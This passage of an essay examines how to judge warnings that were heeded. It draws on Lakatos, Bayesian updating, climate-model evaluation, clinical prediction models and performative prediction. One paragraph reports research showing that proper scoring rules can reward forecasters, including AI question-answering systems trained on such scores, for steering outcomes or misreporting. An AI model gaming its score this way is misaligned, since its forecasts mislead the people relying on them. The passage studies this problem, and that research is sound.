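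### A conditional that nobody tested

The conditional view has its own serious weakness, which is that a conditional forecast goes untested if its condition is never met. Suppose a priest tells a village that the river will flood if people ever stop lighting candles to it. They light candles every night and the river stays within its banks. Nobody has refuted the priest's claim, but there is still no reason to believe it.

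This looks even worse if the warning is read as a "material conditional", which logicians often use and which counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. On that reading, "if nobody had acted, millions would have died" and "if nobody had acted, nobody would have died" are both true once somebody has acted. Warners mean a stronger claim about what would have happened without action, but then they need evidence for it.

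Popper is of limited help here. Scientists can usually test a conditional prediction by making the "if" true, for example by heating a gas to see whether it expands. Testing a disaster warning this way would mean letting the disaster happen, or at least risking it. Popper also thought that a theory earns credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it. By that standard, a heeded warning neither gains nor loses credit when no disaster follows.

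Vague conditions also make a conditional warning hard to check. Someone who warns that disaster will come "unless we change course" can count almost any later action as a change of course. To make a conditional forecast worth checking, the forecaster has to say how much action would be enough and what would happen if people did only some of it.

### Rerunning the forecast with what actually happened

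Popper's account of eclipses suggests a way to judge a heeded warning. A forecast of a particular event combines a theory of what happens under given conditions with an assumption about what those conditions will be. Once the forecast period is over, we can replace the assumed conditions with the actual ones and check whether the theory predicts what happened.

Climate scientists have done something close to this. A climate model takes in a "forcing" and gives a temperature. The forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. The model's builders know physics but have no special insight into how much coal the world will burn. The economist McKitrick (2020), a critic of many climate projections, describes the same split between a model's sensitivity to forcing and the forecast of forcing, and notes that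 the emissions forecasts come from outside the climate model.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. It compared each with observed temperatures from the projection's publication to 2017, or to an earlier date if the projection ended sooner. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little.

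They then corrected for forcing. In about half the projections, the assumed forcing had risen significantly faster or slower than the best estimates of what really happened. So they divided each projection's warming by its own forcing, and did the same for the real world:

implied sensitivity = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is in degrees of warming per doubling. After this correction, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

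The most famous of the projections is the one James Hansen of NASA took to the American Congress in 1988. Hansen had set out three scenarios for future emissions and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated the warming that followed by about 54%. But its forcing had also risen 27% faster than the best estimate of the real figure, mainly because Hansen's team had assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons. Correcting for the difference in forcing makes Scenario B consistent with the observed warming, but only within the margin of error. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that it still gave roughly a fifth too much warming for each unit of forcing.

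Halocarbons include the chlorofluorocarbons that governments began to restrict in the late 1980s to protect the ozone layer. Part of the error in Hansen's climate forecast therefore came from people heeding a different warning.

A forecaster who picks the correction afterwards could use it as an excuse, so it matters that this one could also count against a model. Five projections that had failed the first test passed the second, but one, made by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, passed the first and failed the second. Like several others of its time, it ignored the delay while the oceans take up heat, which made it too sensitive, and it left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low. The two errors had roughly cancelled out. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse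 than assuming no warming at all. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so more projections passed but their average skill did not improve.

The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) concluded that today's models are probably right for "mostly the right reasons". The study supports that conclusion, with some reservations. Three of the 17 projections come from Hansen's 1988 model, so the projections are not all independent tests. The study also divided warming by forcing instead of rerunning the old models. This assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which is reasonable only when forcing rises steadily. Hansen's Scenario C, in which forcing hardly changes after 2000, fails the corrected test, although Scenarios A and B from the same model pass it.

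The correction also supports only the physics. Most of the old projections overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be in the air, and a government that planned for the temperatures in Scenario B would have planned for too much warming, whichever part of the forecast was wrong. Someone deciding how far to trust the next warning needs to know how accurate both the physics and the assumptions fed into it were.

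Climate models also suit this test well because people only partly heeded the warning. Greenhouse gases kept building up, so the models still predicted substantial warming, and anyone who had expected none turned out to be wrong. If governments had stopped the build-up soon after 1988, the corrected forecast would have shown much less warming, and a sceptic's forecast would have looked nearly as good.

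## The Lakatosian view: does "we were heeded" add anything testable?

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warner usually explains that people acted to prevent it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos spent much of his career on explanations of this kind. He thought scientists were entitled to defend a theory against a failed prediction by explaining the failure, and that good scientists did so routinely, provided that others could test the explanation. On this view, we can't judge whether "we were heeded" is a good defence until someone works out what else would have to be true if it were right, and checks.

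### The misbehaving planet

Lakatos made the point with an invented story, in a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. A physicist living before Einstein uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from it. He keeps Newton's laws and suggests that an unknown planet is pulling the first one off course, then calculates its mass and orbit. An astronomer builds a bigger telescope to look for it and finds nothing. The physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, but a satellite sent to look for the cloud doesn't find one. He then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. Either someone proposes yet another assumption or the case is forgotten.

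The physicist never has to admit that Newton was wrong, because Newton's laws determine a planet's path only if nothing else is acting on it, and it is always possible that something else is.

Some thirty pages later Lakatos used the same story as an example of scientific progress, and wrote that each prediction was "in the end verified". He seems to have changed the ending, but the two versions make his point better together. The physicist behaves the same way in both, and the difference is whether anyone finds what he predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made this kind of prediction twice. He explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody ever found that planet.

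Lakatos called the part of a theory that scientists refuse to give up its hard core. Here that is Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. A protective belt of other assumptions surrounds it, about which bodies exist, how heavy they are and how well the telescope works. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and change the belt. A change is progressive if it yields novel predictions, ones that are improbable on the older or rival theory, and at least some of them come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. In an excerpt from the essay, published as *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970), he sums up the rule by saying that scientists have explained a fact only if "a new fact is also explained with it".

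A rescue breaks this rule if it predicts nothing new or if all its new predictions fail. Lakatos called both kinds ad hoc. As an example of the first, he mentions the doctors in Molière's play who explain that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), his favourite example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that workers would grow poorer. When living standards rose instead, they explained the rise with a theory of imperialism. Lakatos complained that they thought up all such explanations after the event and never successfully predicted a surprising fact.

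We can divide a warning in the same way. An engineer who says that a river will flood a town has a core theory about rain, ground and water levels. Her belt includes the usually unstated assumption that nobody will act to prevent the flood. If the town stays dry, she can drop that assumption and say that somebody did act. This has the same logical form as proposing an unseen planet, because both explain a failed prediction by something it left out that affected the result.

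### What the claim has to imply

Lakatos wrote mainly about physics and did not discuss heeded warnings, but we can apply his rule to them. The claim "the disaster did not come because people acted", when added to the original theory, has to imply that no disaster would happen, or it explains nothing. It also has to imply something else, or it is as empty as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Each requirement gives two conditions.

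1. Someone can document the action without relying on the quiet outcome, for example from invoices, laws or inspection reports.
2. On the theory's own account, the action was large enough and early enough to prevent the harm.
3. Those who faced the same hazard and did not act fared worse.
4. The steps that lead from the action to the outcome changed as the theory implies, and someone can measure the change.

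Requiring documents rules out a circular argument, in which the warner infers from the lack of harm that people must have done something. The documents also need dates, because a warner can't take credit for work that began before the warning, as the wheat trials did before Ehrlich's book.

Requiring that the action be large enough can weaken the warner's case. Someone who said that only a complete ban would prevent a disaster can't later claim that a partial ban prevented it. Their theory implied that the disaster would happen despite a partial ban, so the fact that it didn't counts against the theory.

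A claim can meet both demands and still be worthless. The priest who says his candles keep the river from flooding meets them easily, because the whole village has seen the candles burning and he alone decides how many are enough.

The two sides expect different outcomes for people who did nothing. If there was never any danger, those people should have done as well as people who acted. In practice, other factors usually affect the comparison. Those who did nothing may already have been poorer, or less exposed. They may also have benefited from what others did, as unvaccinated people benefit when their neighbours are vaccinated. If they turn out fine, a warner can fairly say they were less exposed or were protected by others, but that is a further assumption and must also imply something testable. Protection by others might imply, for example, that unvaccinated people who live far from anyone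 vaccinated fell ill more often.

Sometimes there is no comparison group, because everyone shares the hazard and the remedy, as all countries share one ozone layer. Evidence that the remedy worked then has to come from the steps between the remedy and its effect. If a vaccination campaign prevented an epidemic, blood tests should show antibodies in vaccinated people before cases fall. A sceptic who thinks the disease was dying out anyway has no reason to expect cases to fall first among people with antibodies.

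### Elephant repellent and a levee

In an old joke, a man scatters powder to keep elephants away. Someone points out that there isn't an elephant for thousands of miles, and he replies that this shows how well the powder works. Suppose he warns a town in Kent that elephants will trample its gardens, the council buys his powder, and no elephant appears for a year.

Suppose too that an engineer warns a riverside town that the river will soon rise more than 5 metres above its normal level, the height at which water enters the streets. The town builds a levee 7 metres high. That winter the river peaks at 6.1 metres and the streets stay dry.

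| | Elephant repellent | Levee |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the action on record?** | Yes: the council has the receipts | Yes: anyone can walk along it |
| **Was it enough, on the theory's own account?** | Yes: the seller says a spoonful per street will do | Yes: the levee was 0.9 metres higher than the river |
| **Did those who did nothing fare worse?** | No: towns without powder had no elephants either | Yes: a village upstream, whose streets also flood at 5 metres, was under about a metre of water |
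| **Did the steps in between change?** | No: nobody has found tracks that lead up to the powder and turn back | Yes: silt on the river side of the levee shows that the water stood above street level |

The seller might still defend his powder by saying that its scent carries to the neighbouring towns, but then towns 200 miles away should have elephants, and they don't. This matches the first ending of Lakatos's planet story. If he says instead that elephants can sense when a county is on its guard, he is no longer predicting anything, just like Molière's doctors.

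The engineer's claim that the levee saved the town passes, but it could have failed. If the river had peaked at 4 metres, the town would have stayed dry without a levee, and she could not have made the claim. If the river had reached 8 metres and the streets had still been dry, her account of how the town floods would have been seriously flawed. The choice of village also matters, because a levee can push water onto the opposite bank. A village there might have flooded because of the levee, in which case it doesn't show what would have happened without one.

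### Facts that the warner has already used

The table rightly does not count the dry streets as evidence for the levee. In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed that a fact supports a hypothesis only if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was built to solve. John Worrall, another colleague, later put it more simply: "one can't use the same fact twice" (quoted in Carrier's *On Novel Facts*). People say "we were heeded" because the disaster did not come, so its absence cannot also be evidence for that claim.

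The same applies to numbers. In the epidemic imagined earlier, the epidemiologist forecast 500,000 deaths if nobody took precautions, and 100,000 people died. Suppose she calculates from those two figures that precautions cut the toll by 80%. A model that uses this percentage will reproduce the 100,000 deaths exactly, but so will a sceptic's model in which 100,000 people were always going to die. She needs to estimate the reduction independently, for example from surveys of how far people reduced their contacts and studies of how the disease spreads. If that estimate is also about 80%, the match is evidence for her model.

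Zahar's rule, unlike Lakatos's original one, allows old facts to count as support. Astronomers had known about the irregularity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for it in 1915. Most physicists saw this as a triumph, but on a strict reading of Lakatos it gave the theory no support, because the fact was not new. Zahar argued that it counted because Einstein had not designed the theory to explain it, and Lakatos accepted the amendment. By the same reasoning, the flood in the upstream village can support the engineer's claim even if everyone already knew about the flood when she made it, as long as she did not design the claim to fit the flood.

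Alan Musgrave, who edited the 1970 volume with Lakatos, objected that two scientists with the same theory and the same evidence could be judged differently, depending on how each had arrived at the theory. It can also be very hard to find out what someone built a claim around. Carrier points out that historians cannot agree on what Lavoisier was trying to explain when he began the work that led to the oxygen theory. Candidates include the fizzing of gases out of solids, the weight that metals gain when heated, and the disappearance of diamonds in a furnace. Even Zahar's best example is doubtful, because Einstein wrote to a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit.

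Carrier's own test requires a hypothesis to explain at least one further, independent fact that the rival theory either conflicts with or does not cover. It does not matter what the theorist had in mind. In disputes over heeded warnings, the rival is usually the theory that there was never any danger. That theory accounts for the dry town as well as the engineer's does, but not for a metre of water upstream. However, the test alone would not catch a warner who searched twenty villages for one that had had a bad winter. Warners can remove that suspicion by publishing, before anyone knows the result, which places they expect to do worse and by roughly how much.

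### The size of the disaster

A claim that meets all four conditions gives good reason to think that the hazard was real and that the action reduced it, but it may give almost no reason to think the disaster would have been as large as the warner said.

Suppose the engineer had also forecast 2,000 deaths, because she expected water in 1,000 houses with four people in each and thought half of those people would drown. Someone who expected the same flood but thought one in 200 would drown would have forecast 20 deaths. Both would have expected the same river gauge reading, silt on the levee and depth of water upstream, so none of that evidence favours either forecast.

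Lakatos faced a related problem. By his definitions, a scientist could make a theory progressive by tacking on an unrelated prediction that came true. He conceded that the addition must be connected to the theory by more than the word "and", and that this requirement brought back some of the judgements about simplicity he had hoped to avoid. People who issue warnings can do the reverse and tack an alarming death toll onto sound hydraulics. If the water then behaves as predicted, people may trust the death toll more than they should. Ehrlich correctly predicted that the world's population would keep growing quickly, as did many people who expected no famine. That success therefore didn't support his forecast of mass starvation.

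The engineer can reply by testing more of the chain. If 400 people live in the flooded village and two drowned, the death rate is one in 200, which favours the forecast of 20 deaths. A comparison group that suffered harm is therefore evidence about scale as well as mechanism. But neighbours who can send boats to one flooded village may have none to spare when a whole region is under water. The larger the predicted disaster, the less a small one can show about it, and if the harm would reach everyone at once, there may be no comparison group that has been through anything similar.

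So the objection largely stands. Successful predictions support a forecast only up to the last step in the causal chain that has been tested, and any later steps need separate arguments. This hurts the forecaster's reputation more than the case for acting on the warning, since a town might well build a levee to save 20 people.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Judging a research programme by Lakatos's criteria can also take a long time. Copernicus's theory of 1543 implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly against the others as the Earth goes round the Sun, but nobody detected the shift until 1838. Lakatos says that astronomers accepted Mercury's orbit as a problem for Newton's theory eighty-five years before they accepted it as a refutation. He concluded that "rationality works much slower than most people tend to think", and that critics should be lenient with young research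 programmes.

Astronomers could wait to detect the shift in the stars because the delay put nobody in danger. But a town that waits for evidence confirming the engineer's theory may get that evidence from a flood.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume that standards allowing such a delay have practical force only if they come with a time limit. Without one, a warner whose predictions keep failing can say that the successes are still on the way. But any limit, he argued, is arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

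Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused appraising a research programme with advising people what to do about it. He thought it "perfectly rational to play a risky game" if the players are honest with themselves about the risk, so a scientist may stay with a degenerating programme as long as he admits its poor record. Yet in the same passage Lakatos told journal editors to refuse such a scientist's papers and foundations to refuse to fund him, which sounds like advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Lakatos's position to a police force that may call people criminals but never arrest them, and regards Feyerabend's challenge as still unanswered.

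The distinction is more useful to a town council than it was to Lakatos. The council needs an honest account of the engineer's record, which it can weigh against the price of a levee and the damage a flood would do. The record doesn't have to settle what the council should do. If levees are cheap, the council may sensibly build one based on a new theory with few successes.

The council can do part of the appraisal right away. Lakatos thought that people could usually check at once whether a theory makes new predictions, and that only finding out whether they are true takes time. The council can ask the engineer what the gauge will show after the next heavy rain, while the river is still well below the streets. If she can't make any predictions like this, she is asking the council to take her word for it. If she makes several and they come true, she will have a track record before the flood,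 though mostly for predicting water levels rather than deaths.

The council would still like to know how probable the flood is, given that record, but Lakatos would not have offered a probability. He thought little of philosophers who tried to assign probabilities to theories, and wrote that their research programme had "been degenerating for a long time".

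## The Bayesian view: how much a quiet outcome should change belief

A town council can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, to estimate the probability that a hazard was real when no disaster followed the warning. The council starts with the odds, before the outcome was known, that the hazard was real and not that there was never any danger. It multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of no disaster if the hazard was real divided by the probability of no disaster if there was never any danger. The result is the new odds that the hazard was real.

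### The formula

Let *q* be the chance of disaster if the hazard is real and people ignore it. Let *e* be the response effectiveness, the share of that chance that the preventive action removed. If *q* is 0.9 and the action halved the risk, then *e* is 0.5 and the remaining chance of disaster is 0.45. In general the remaining chance is *q*(1 − *e*), so:

chance of a quiet outcome if the hazard is real = 1 − *q*(1 − *e*)

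chance of a quiet outcome if it is not = 1

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio, 1 − *q*(1 − *e*). If someone gave the hazard even odds, with *q* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.95, the ratio is 0.955. Their new odds are 0.955 to 1, which is a probability of 0.955 / 1.955, or about 49%. The table gives the probability that someone who started at 50% should assign to the hazard after a quiet outcome.

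| | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong response** (*e* = 0.95) | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| **Moderate response** (*e* = 0.5) | 35% | 43% | 49% |
| **No response** (*e* = 0) | 9% | 33% | 47% |

A quiet outcome should hardly change anyone's mind if the response was strong. But if people did nothing about a hazard that should have struck nine times in ten, someone who believed the warning should give up most of that belief. When *q* is only 0.1, even the bottom row stays close to 50%, because a real risk of that size usually doesn't strike anyway.

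No figure in the table is above 50%. The likelihood ratio can't exceed 1, so however good the response was, a quiet outcome can only lower the probability that the hazard was real or leave it unchanged.

People with different starting beliefs multiply their odds by the same ratio but can still disagree widely afterwards. If nobody acted and *q* was 0.9, someone who began at 90% should fall to 47%, and someone who began at 10% should fall to 1%.

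### Choosing the numbers

The value of *e* has to come from something other than the quiet outcome, such as tests of the levee or trials of the vaccine.

Someone who already believes in the hazard can still learn about *e* from the quiet outcome. Suppose that beforehand the response seemed equally likely to be excellent (*e* = 0.95) or useless (*e* = 0). Only the average, 0.475, enters the formula, and belief in the hazard falls from 50% to 35%. But someone who was already certain of the hazard should now be about 91% sure that the response was excellent, since the disaster would probably have happened if the response had been useless. That 91% is correct for her, but it shouldn't persuade a sceptic, because it assumes that the hazard was real.

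The warner should also fix *q* before the event. If she said 0.9, nobody acted and nothing happened, her belief should fall from 50% to 9%. If she later says she only meant 0.2, it only has to fall to 44%. But she chose 0.2 to fit the quiet outcome, which Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, would call accommodation rather than prediction. The revised figure may be right, but it is a much weaker warning than the one she gave.

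The ratios from many quiet places should not be multiplied together when the places share a levee design or a storm. Suppose ten towns heed the same warning, build the same kind of levee and all stay dry. With the average *e* of 0.475, each town has a ratio of 0.5275, and multiplying all ten would lower belief in the warning from 50% to below 0.2%. That is too low, because the levee design works either everywhere or nowhere. If it works, the chance that all ten towns stay dry is 63%, and a calculation that allows for this leaves belief at about 24%. If a single storm determines the outcome for all ten towns, they count as one case and belief should fall only to 35%.

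Classifying hazards as real or not also leaves out those that are real but milder than the warner said. Suppose someone gives 40% to no hazard, 40% to a mild one with *q* = 0.2 and 20% to a severe one with *q* = 0.9, and the response halved the risk in either case. After a quiet outcome, these probabilities become about 46%, 41% and 13%. The probability of some hazard has fallen only from 60% to 54%, but the probability of a severe one has fallen by more than a third. Both figures are correct, though the warner will probably quote the first and the sceptic the second.

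### When treatment makes a forecast look wrong

Doctors meet this problem constantly, but unlike people who warn of one-off disasters, they have thousands of similar cases. Hospitals use statistical models to predict which patients are in danger. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors see a high score, give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's pressure holds. Anyone who later compares the forecasts with the outcomes will think the model overestimates the risk. Effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate, and doctors may stop using it.

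In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this with a published model. They altered the patient data as if doctors had acted on the model's alerts, and varied how often the doctors did so and how often the treatment then prevented the harm. They call the second rate "intervention effectiveness", and it is very close to *e*. As both rates approached 1, the standard measures of accuracy dropped sharply, although the model had not changed.

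The proposed remedy is to add back the cases that treatment prevented. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without treatment, and treatment saves 30 of the 40. The hospital sees only 10 cases, so the model seems to be right 10% of the time. If a separate study of the treatment shows that it prevented 30 cases, the hospital can correct the figure to 40%. If the study wrongly puts the number at 15, the corrected figure will be 25%. The correction is therefore only as accurate as the study's estimate, which depends on the assumption, never fully testable, that the researchers have measured everything that affects both who gets treated and who falls ill.

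Another approach is to test the model on untreated patients, since a model of risk without treatment ought to be right about them. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) found that leaving out the treated patients works if doctors chose them at random. But doctors usually treat the sickest. In the paper's simulations, a better method was to weight each untreated patient by 1 divided by the chance that such a patient goes untreated. As an invented example, take a hospital where doctors treat 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones.

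| | High risk | Low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Untreated** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **Untreated who fall ill** | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| **Weight** | 5 | 1.25 | |
| **Weighted cases** | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Only 18% of the untreated patients fell ill, but if doctors had treated nobody, the weighted figure of 60 out of 200, or 30%, would have fallen ill.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extended the method to treatments that begin at different times. They stop following a patient when he departs from the treatment plan being studied, and give more weight to similar patients who keep to it. They can then estimate the Brier score that the predictions would have had if everyone had followed the plan. They tried this on predictions used in allocating donor livers. Such checks are rarer than they should be. They cite a review of 13 studies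 that made predictions of this kind, none of which had tested how well the predictions performed.

The method relies on three main assumptions. First, treated and untreated patients who look alike in the records must have had the same prospects before treatment. Second, the outcome we see in someone who followed a plan must be the one the plan would have produced. Third, every kind of patient must have some chance of going untreated. Public warnings often break the first assumption, because countries that ignore a warning tend to differ from those that heed it. If every country heeds the warning, the third assumption fails too, and weighting can't correct for this because there are no unheeding countries to weight.

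*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) in effect recommends conditional forecasts. It says developers should state from the start which treatment decision a model is for, and choose the risk it predicts to suit that decision.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast can also keep looking accurate, even when it is wrong, because people acted on it. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mayli Mertens gives the example of doctors who predict that a coma patient won't recover and therefore withdraw life support. The patient then dies whether or not the prediction was right, so the hospital never discovers its mistakes.

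*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a subtler case. A cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects, and decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping. Suppose that when everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones lived for six months. After the change, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%. The gap between the groups has widened, so the model separates them better than before.

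Accuracy here means discrimination, which is how well a model ranks people by risk. Calibration is different. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The cancer model is poorly calibrated after the change, since only 20% of those patients survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in the simple setting they studied, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no useful difference, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect.

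If a forecast describes what will happen under existing habits and prompts an effective response, it should become less accurate. But a loss of accuracy doesn't show that the response was effective, since bad forecasts are inaccurate too. The authors recommend a trial that gives the model to some doctors, chosen at random, and not to others. This would show whether the model helps patients, though not whether each of its risk estimates was right.

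### Learning from outcomes that the forecast changed

Computer scientists call forecasts "performative" if they influence what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the subject to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would always invalidate themselves. Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem was an answer to that kind of pessimism. The modern field dates from 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues proposed measuring a model's error on the data that appear after people have reacted to the model.

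A forecaster can reduce her prediction error either by learning, so that her model fits the world as it is more closely, or by steering the world into a state that is easier to predict. You can't tell from a good score alone which she did.

When a model's accuracy slips, engineers usually retrain it on newer data. If its forecasts are self-negating, retraining can make the next one badly wrong. In the epidemic imagined earlier, a forecast of *x* deaths leads to 500,000 − 0.8*x* deaths. Suppose the epidemiologist forecasts each new epidemic by repeating the last toll. She first forecasts 500,000 deaths, and 100,000 people die. She then forecasts 100,000, and 420,000 die. The next tolls are 164,000 and about 369,000, and the swings shrink until the forecast and the toll both settle at about 278,000.

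Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting point performatively stable. They proved that repeated retraining reaches one under certain conditions, including that the data respond weakly enough to the model. If people react more strongly, so that 0.8 becomes 1.1, the epidemiologist never reaches a stable forecast. Her forecast of 500,000 deaths prevents them all, so she forecasts none next time, and 500,000 people die. Even a stable forecast may be a poor one to publish. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never give anyone a reason to change it.

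To do better, the epidemiologist has to know how much her own forecast affected the toll. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang showed in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) that one generally can't learn a forecast's effect from past records if the forecast follows mechanically from the facts. If an agency issues a warning whenever the river passes 5 metres, nobody ever sees a 6-metre river without a warning, so nobody can separate the warning's effect from the water's. They also found exceptions, including forecasts with some randomness and forecasts that change in steps. In the second case, a river at 5.01 metres differs from one at 4.99 metres in very little except the warning.

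### Scores that reward the wrong forecast

A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. The Brier score is proper as long as her forecast doesn't affect the event. If she forecasts *p* and the true probability is *f*, her expected score (where lower is better) splits into two parts:

(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The first part is her error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when *f* is 50%. When *f* depends on *p*, she can do better by accepting a small error if that makes the event more predictable. Suppose two towns react differently to flood forecasts.

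| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk after a forecast of *p*** | 0.5 − 0.5*p* | 0.9 − 0.3*p* |
| **Honest forecast** | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| **Expected score if honest** | 0.222 | 0.213 |
| **Forecast with the best score** | 37.5% | 65.6% |
| **Risk after that forecast** | 31.3% | 70.3% |
| **Expected score for that forecast** | 0.219 | 0.211 |

An honest forecast matches the risk that follows it. A forecaster who cares only about her score will exaggerate the danger in Town A, which makes that town safer, and understate it in Town B, which makes that town more dangerous.

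The distortions in the table are small, but in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. They proved that every strictly proper scoring rule rewards dishonesty in some cases, even where exactly one honest forecast exists. For yes-or-no events, they could design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided the forecaster's influence is limited, but they proved that this is impossible for more than two outcomes. They were partly concerned with AI systems that only answer questions, which developers might train with such scores.

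Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, suggests paying forecasters a flat fee and penalizing them if an audit finds that they misreported. This removes their reason to manipulate events, but the auditor needs some idea of the true probability, which is what the forecaster was supposed to provide.

### Testing the option that nobody chose

Conditional forecasts avoid part of the problem because they can stay true however people respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that this works reliably only if the condition covers every way the forecast affects the outcome. For example, a forecast might say that there will be a large Covid-19 outbreak without social distancing rules but not with them. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home even without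 rules, its first half may no longer be true.

When a forecast gives the chance of success under each of two options, only the forecast for the chosen option gets tested, so a forecaster can sometimes improve her score by lying about the other. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker picks whichever option has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the decision-maker picks the first option and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, her expected score improves to about 0.19, and her false forecast is never tested.

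Decision markets, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, are designed to close this loophole. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. A decision market has a separate set of contracts for each option. As Wang and Pfeiffer explain in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), the decision-maker must choose partly by lottery, so that every option has some chance of being picked, and must divide the payoffs by the chance that the chosen option had.

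Suppose the decision-maker takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. Payoffs on the unlikely option are multiplied by 20. Since 20 × 0.05 is 1, traders gain or lose as much on average from each forecast as they would if the decision-maker were certain to test it. The liar in the last example would now expect to lose money by reporting 20%. Statisticians weight untreated patients in the same way, because a few cases have to represent the many that went the other way.

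A council could reasonably use a lottery to choose between two flood leaflets, but not to leave a town without a levee just to find out whether the engineer was right. Lowering the chance of the dangerous option doesn't help much, because at a chance of one in a million the payoffs have to be a million times larger. Ansari and colleagues raise a similar ethical objection to withholding a model's alerts from randomly chosen patients, even though doing so would give an accurate check on the model.

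### Bayes and Lakatos compared

Bayesians and Lakatos agree that the warner gets no credit for the quiet outcome itself, and both want evidence that would be surprising if there had been no danger. Suppose the village upstream had an 80% chance of flooding if the engineer's theory was right and a 5% chance if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio for the flooded village is then 16. Combining it with the ratio of 0.955 for the dry town behind its strong levee raises belief from 50% to about 94%. The increase comes from the flooded village, which is the kind of fact that Lakatos wanted a rescue to predict.

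Lakatos and Bayesians use different tests for a claim that someone thought up after the event to rescue a prediction. Lakatos asked whether the claim predicted anything new, while a Bayesian asks how probable it was before the event. A Bayesian can therefore accept a claim that was thought up late if it was likely all along.

Choosing *e* after seeing the outcome is the Bayesian form of an ad hoc rescue. Suppose that, before the outcome was known, the evidence suggested a 10% chance that the response was excellent (*e* = 0.95) and a 90% chance that it was useless (*e* = 0), with *q* at 0.9. When no disaster comes, the warner concludes that the response must have been excellent, uses *e* = 0.95, and lowers her belief only from 50% to 49%. She should have weighted both possibilities by their original probabilities, which would have lowered it to 16%.

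The warner can easily explain the quiet outcome by assuming that the response was excellent, but that assumption was improbable to begin with. Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, treats this as a trade-off between likelihood and prior probability. *On Not Counting the Cost* distinguishes the loss a theory suffers when it needs an improbable assumption from the bad reasoning of someone who ignores that loss. The warner may keep her assumption if she accepts the 16%. If she later finds test results showing that the response was excellent, she can raise *e* and recover most of the loss.

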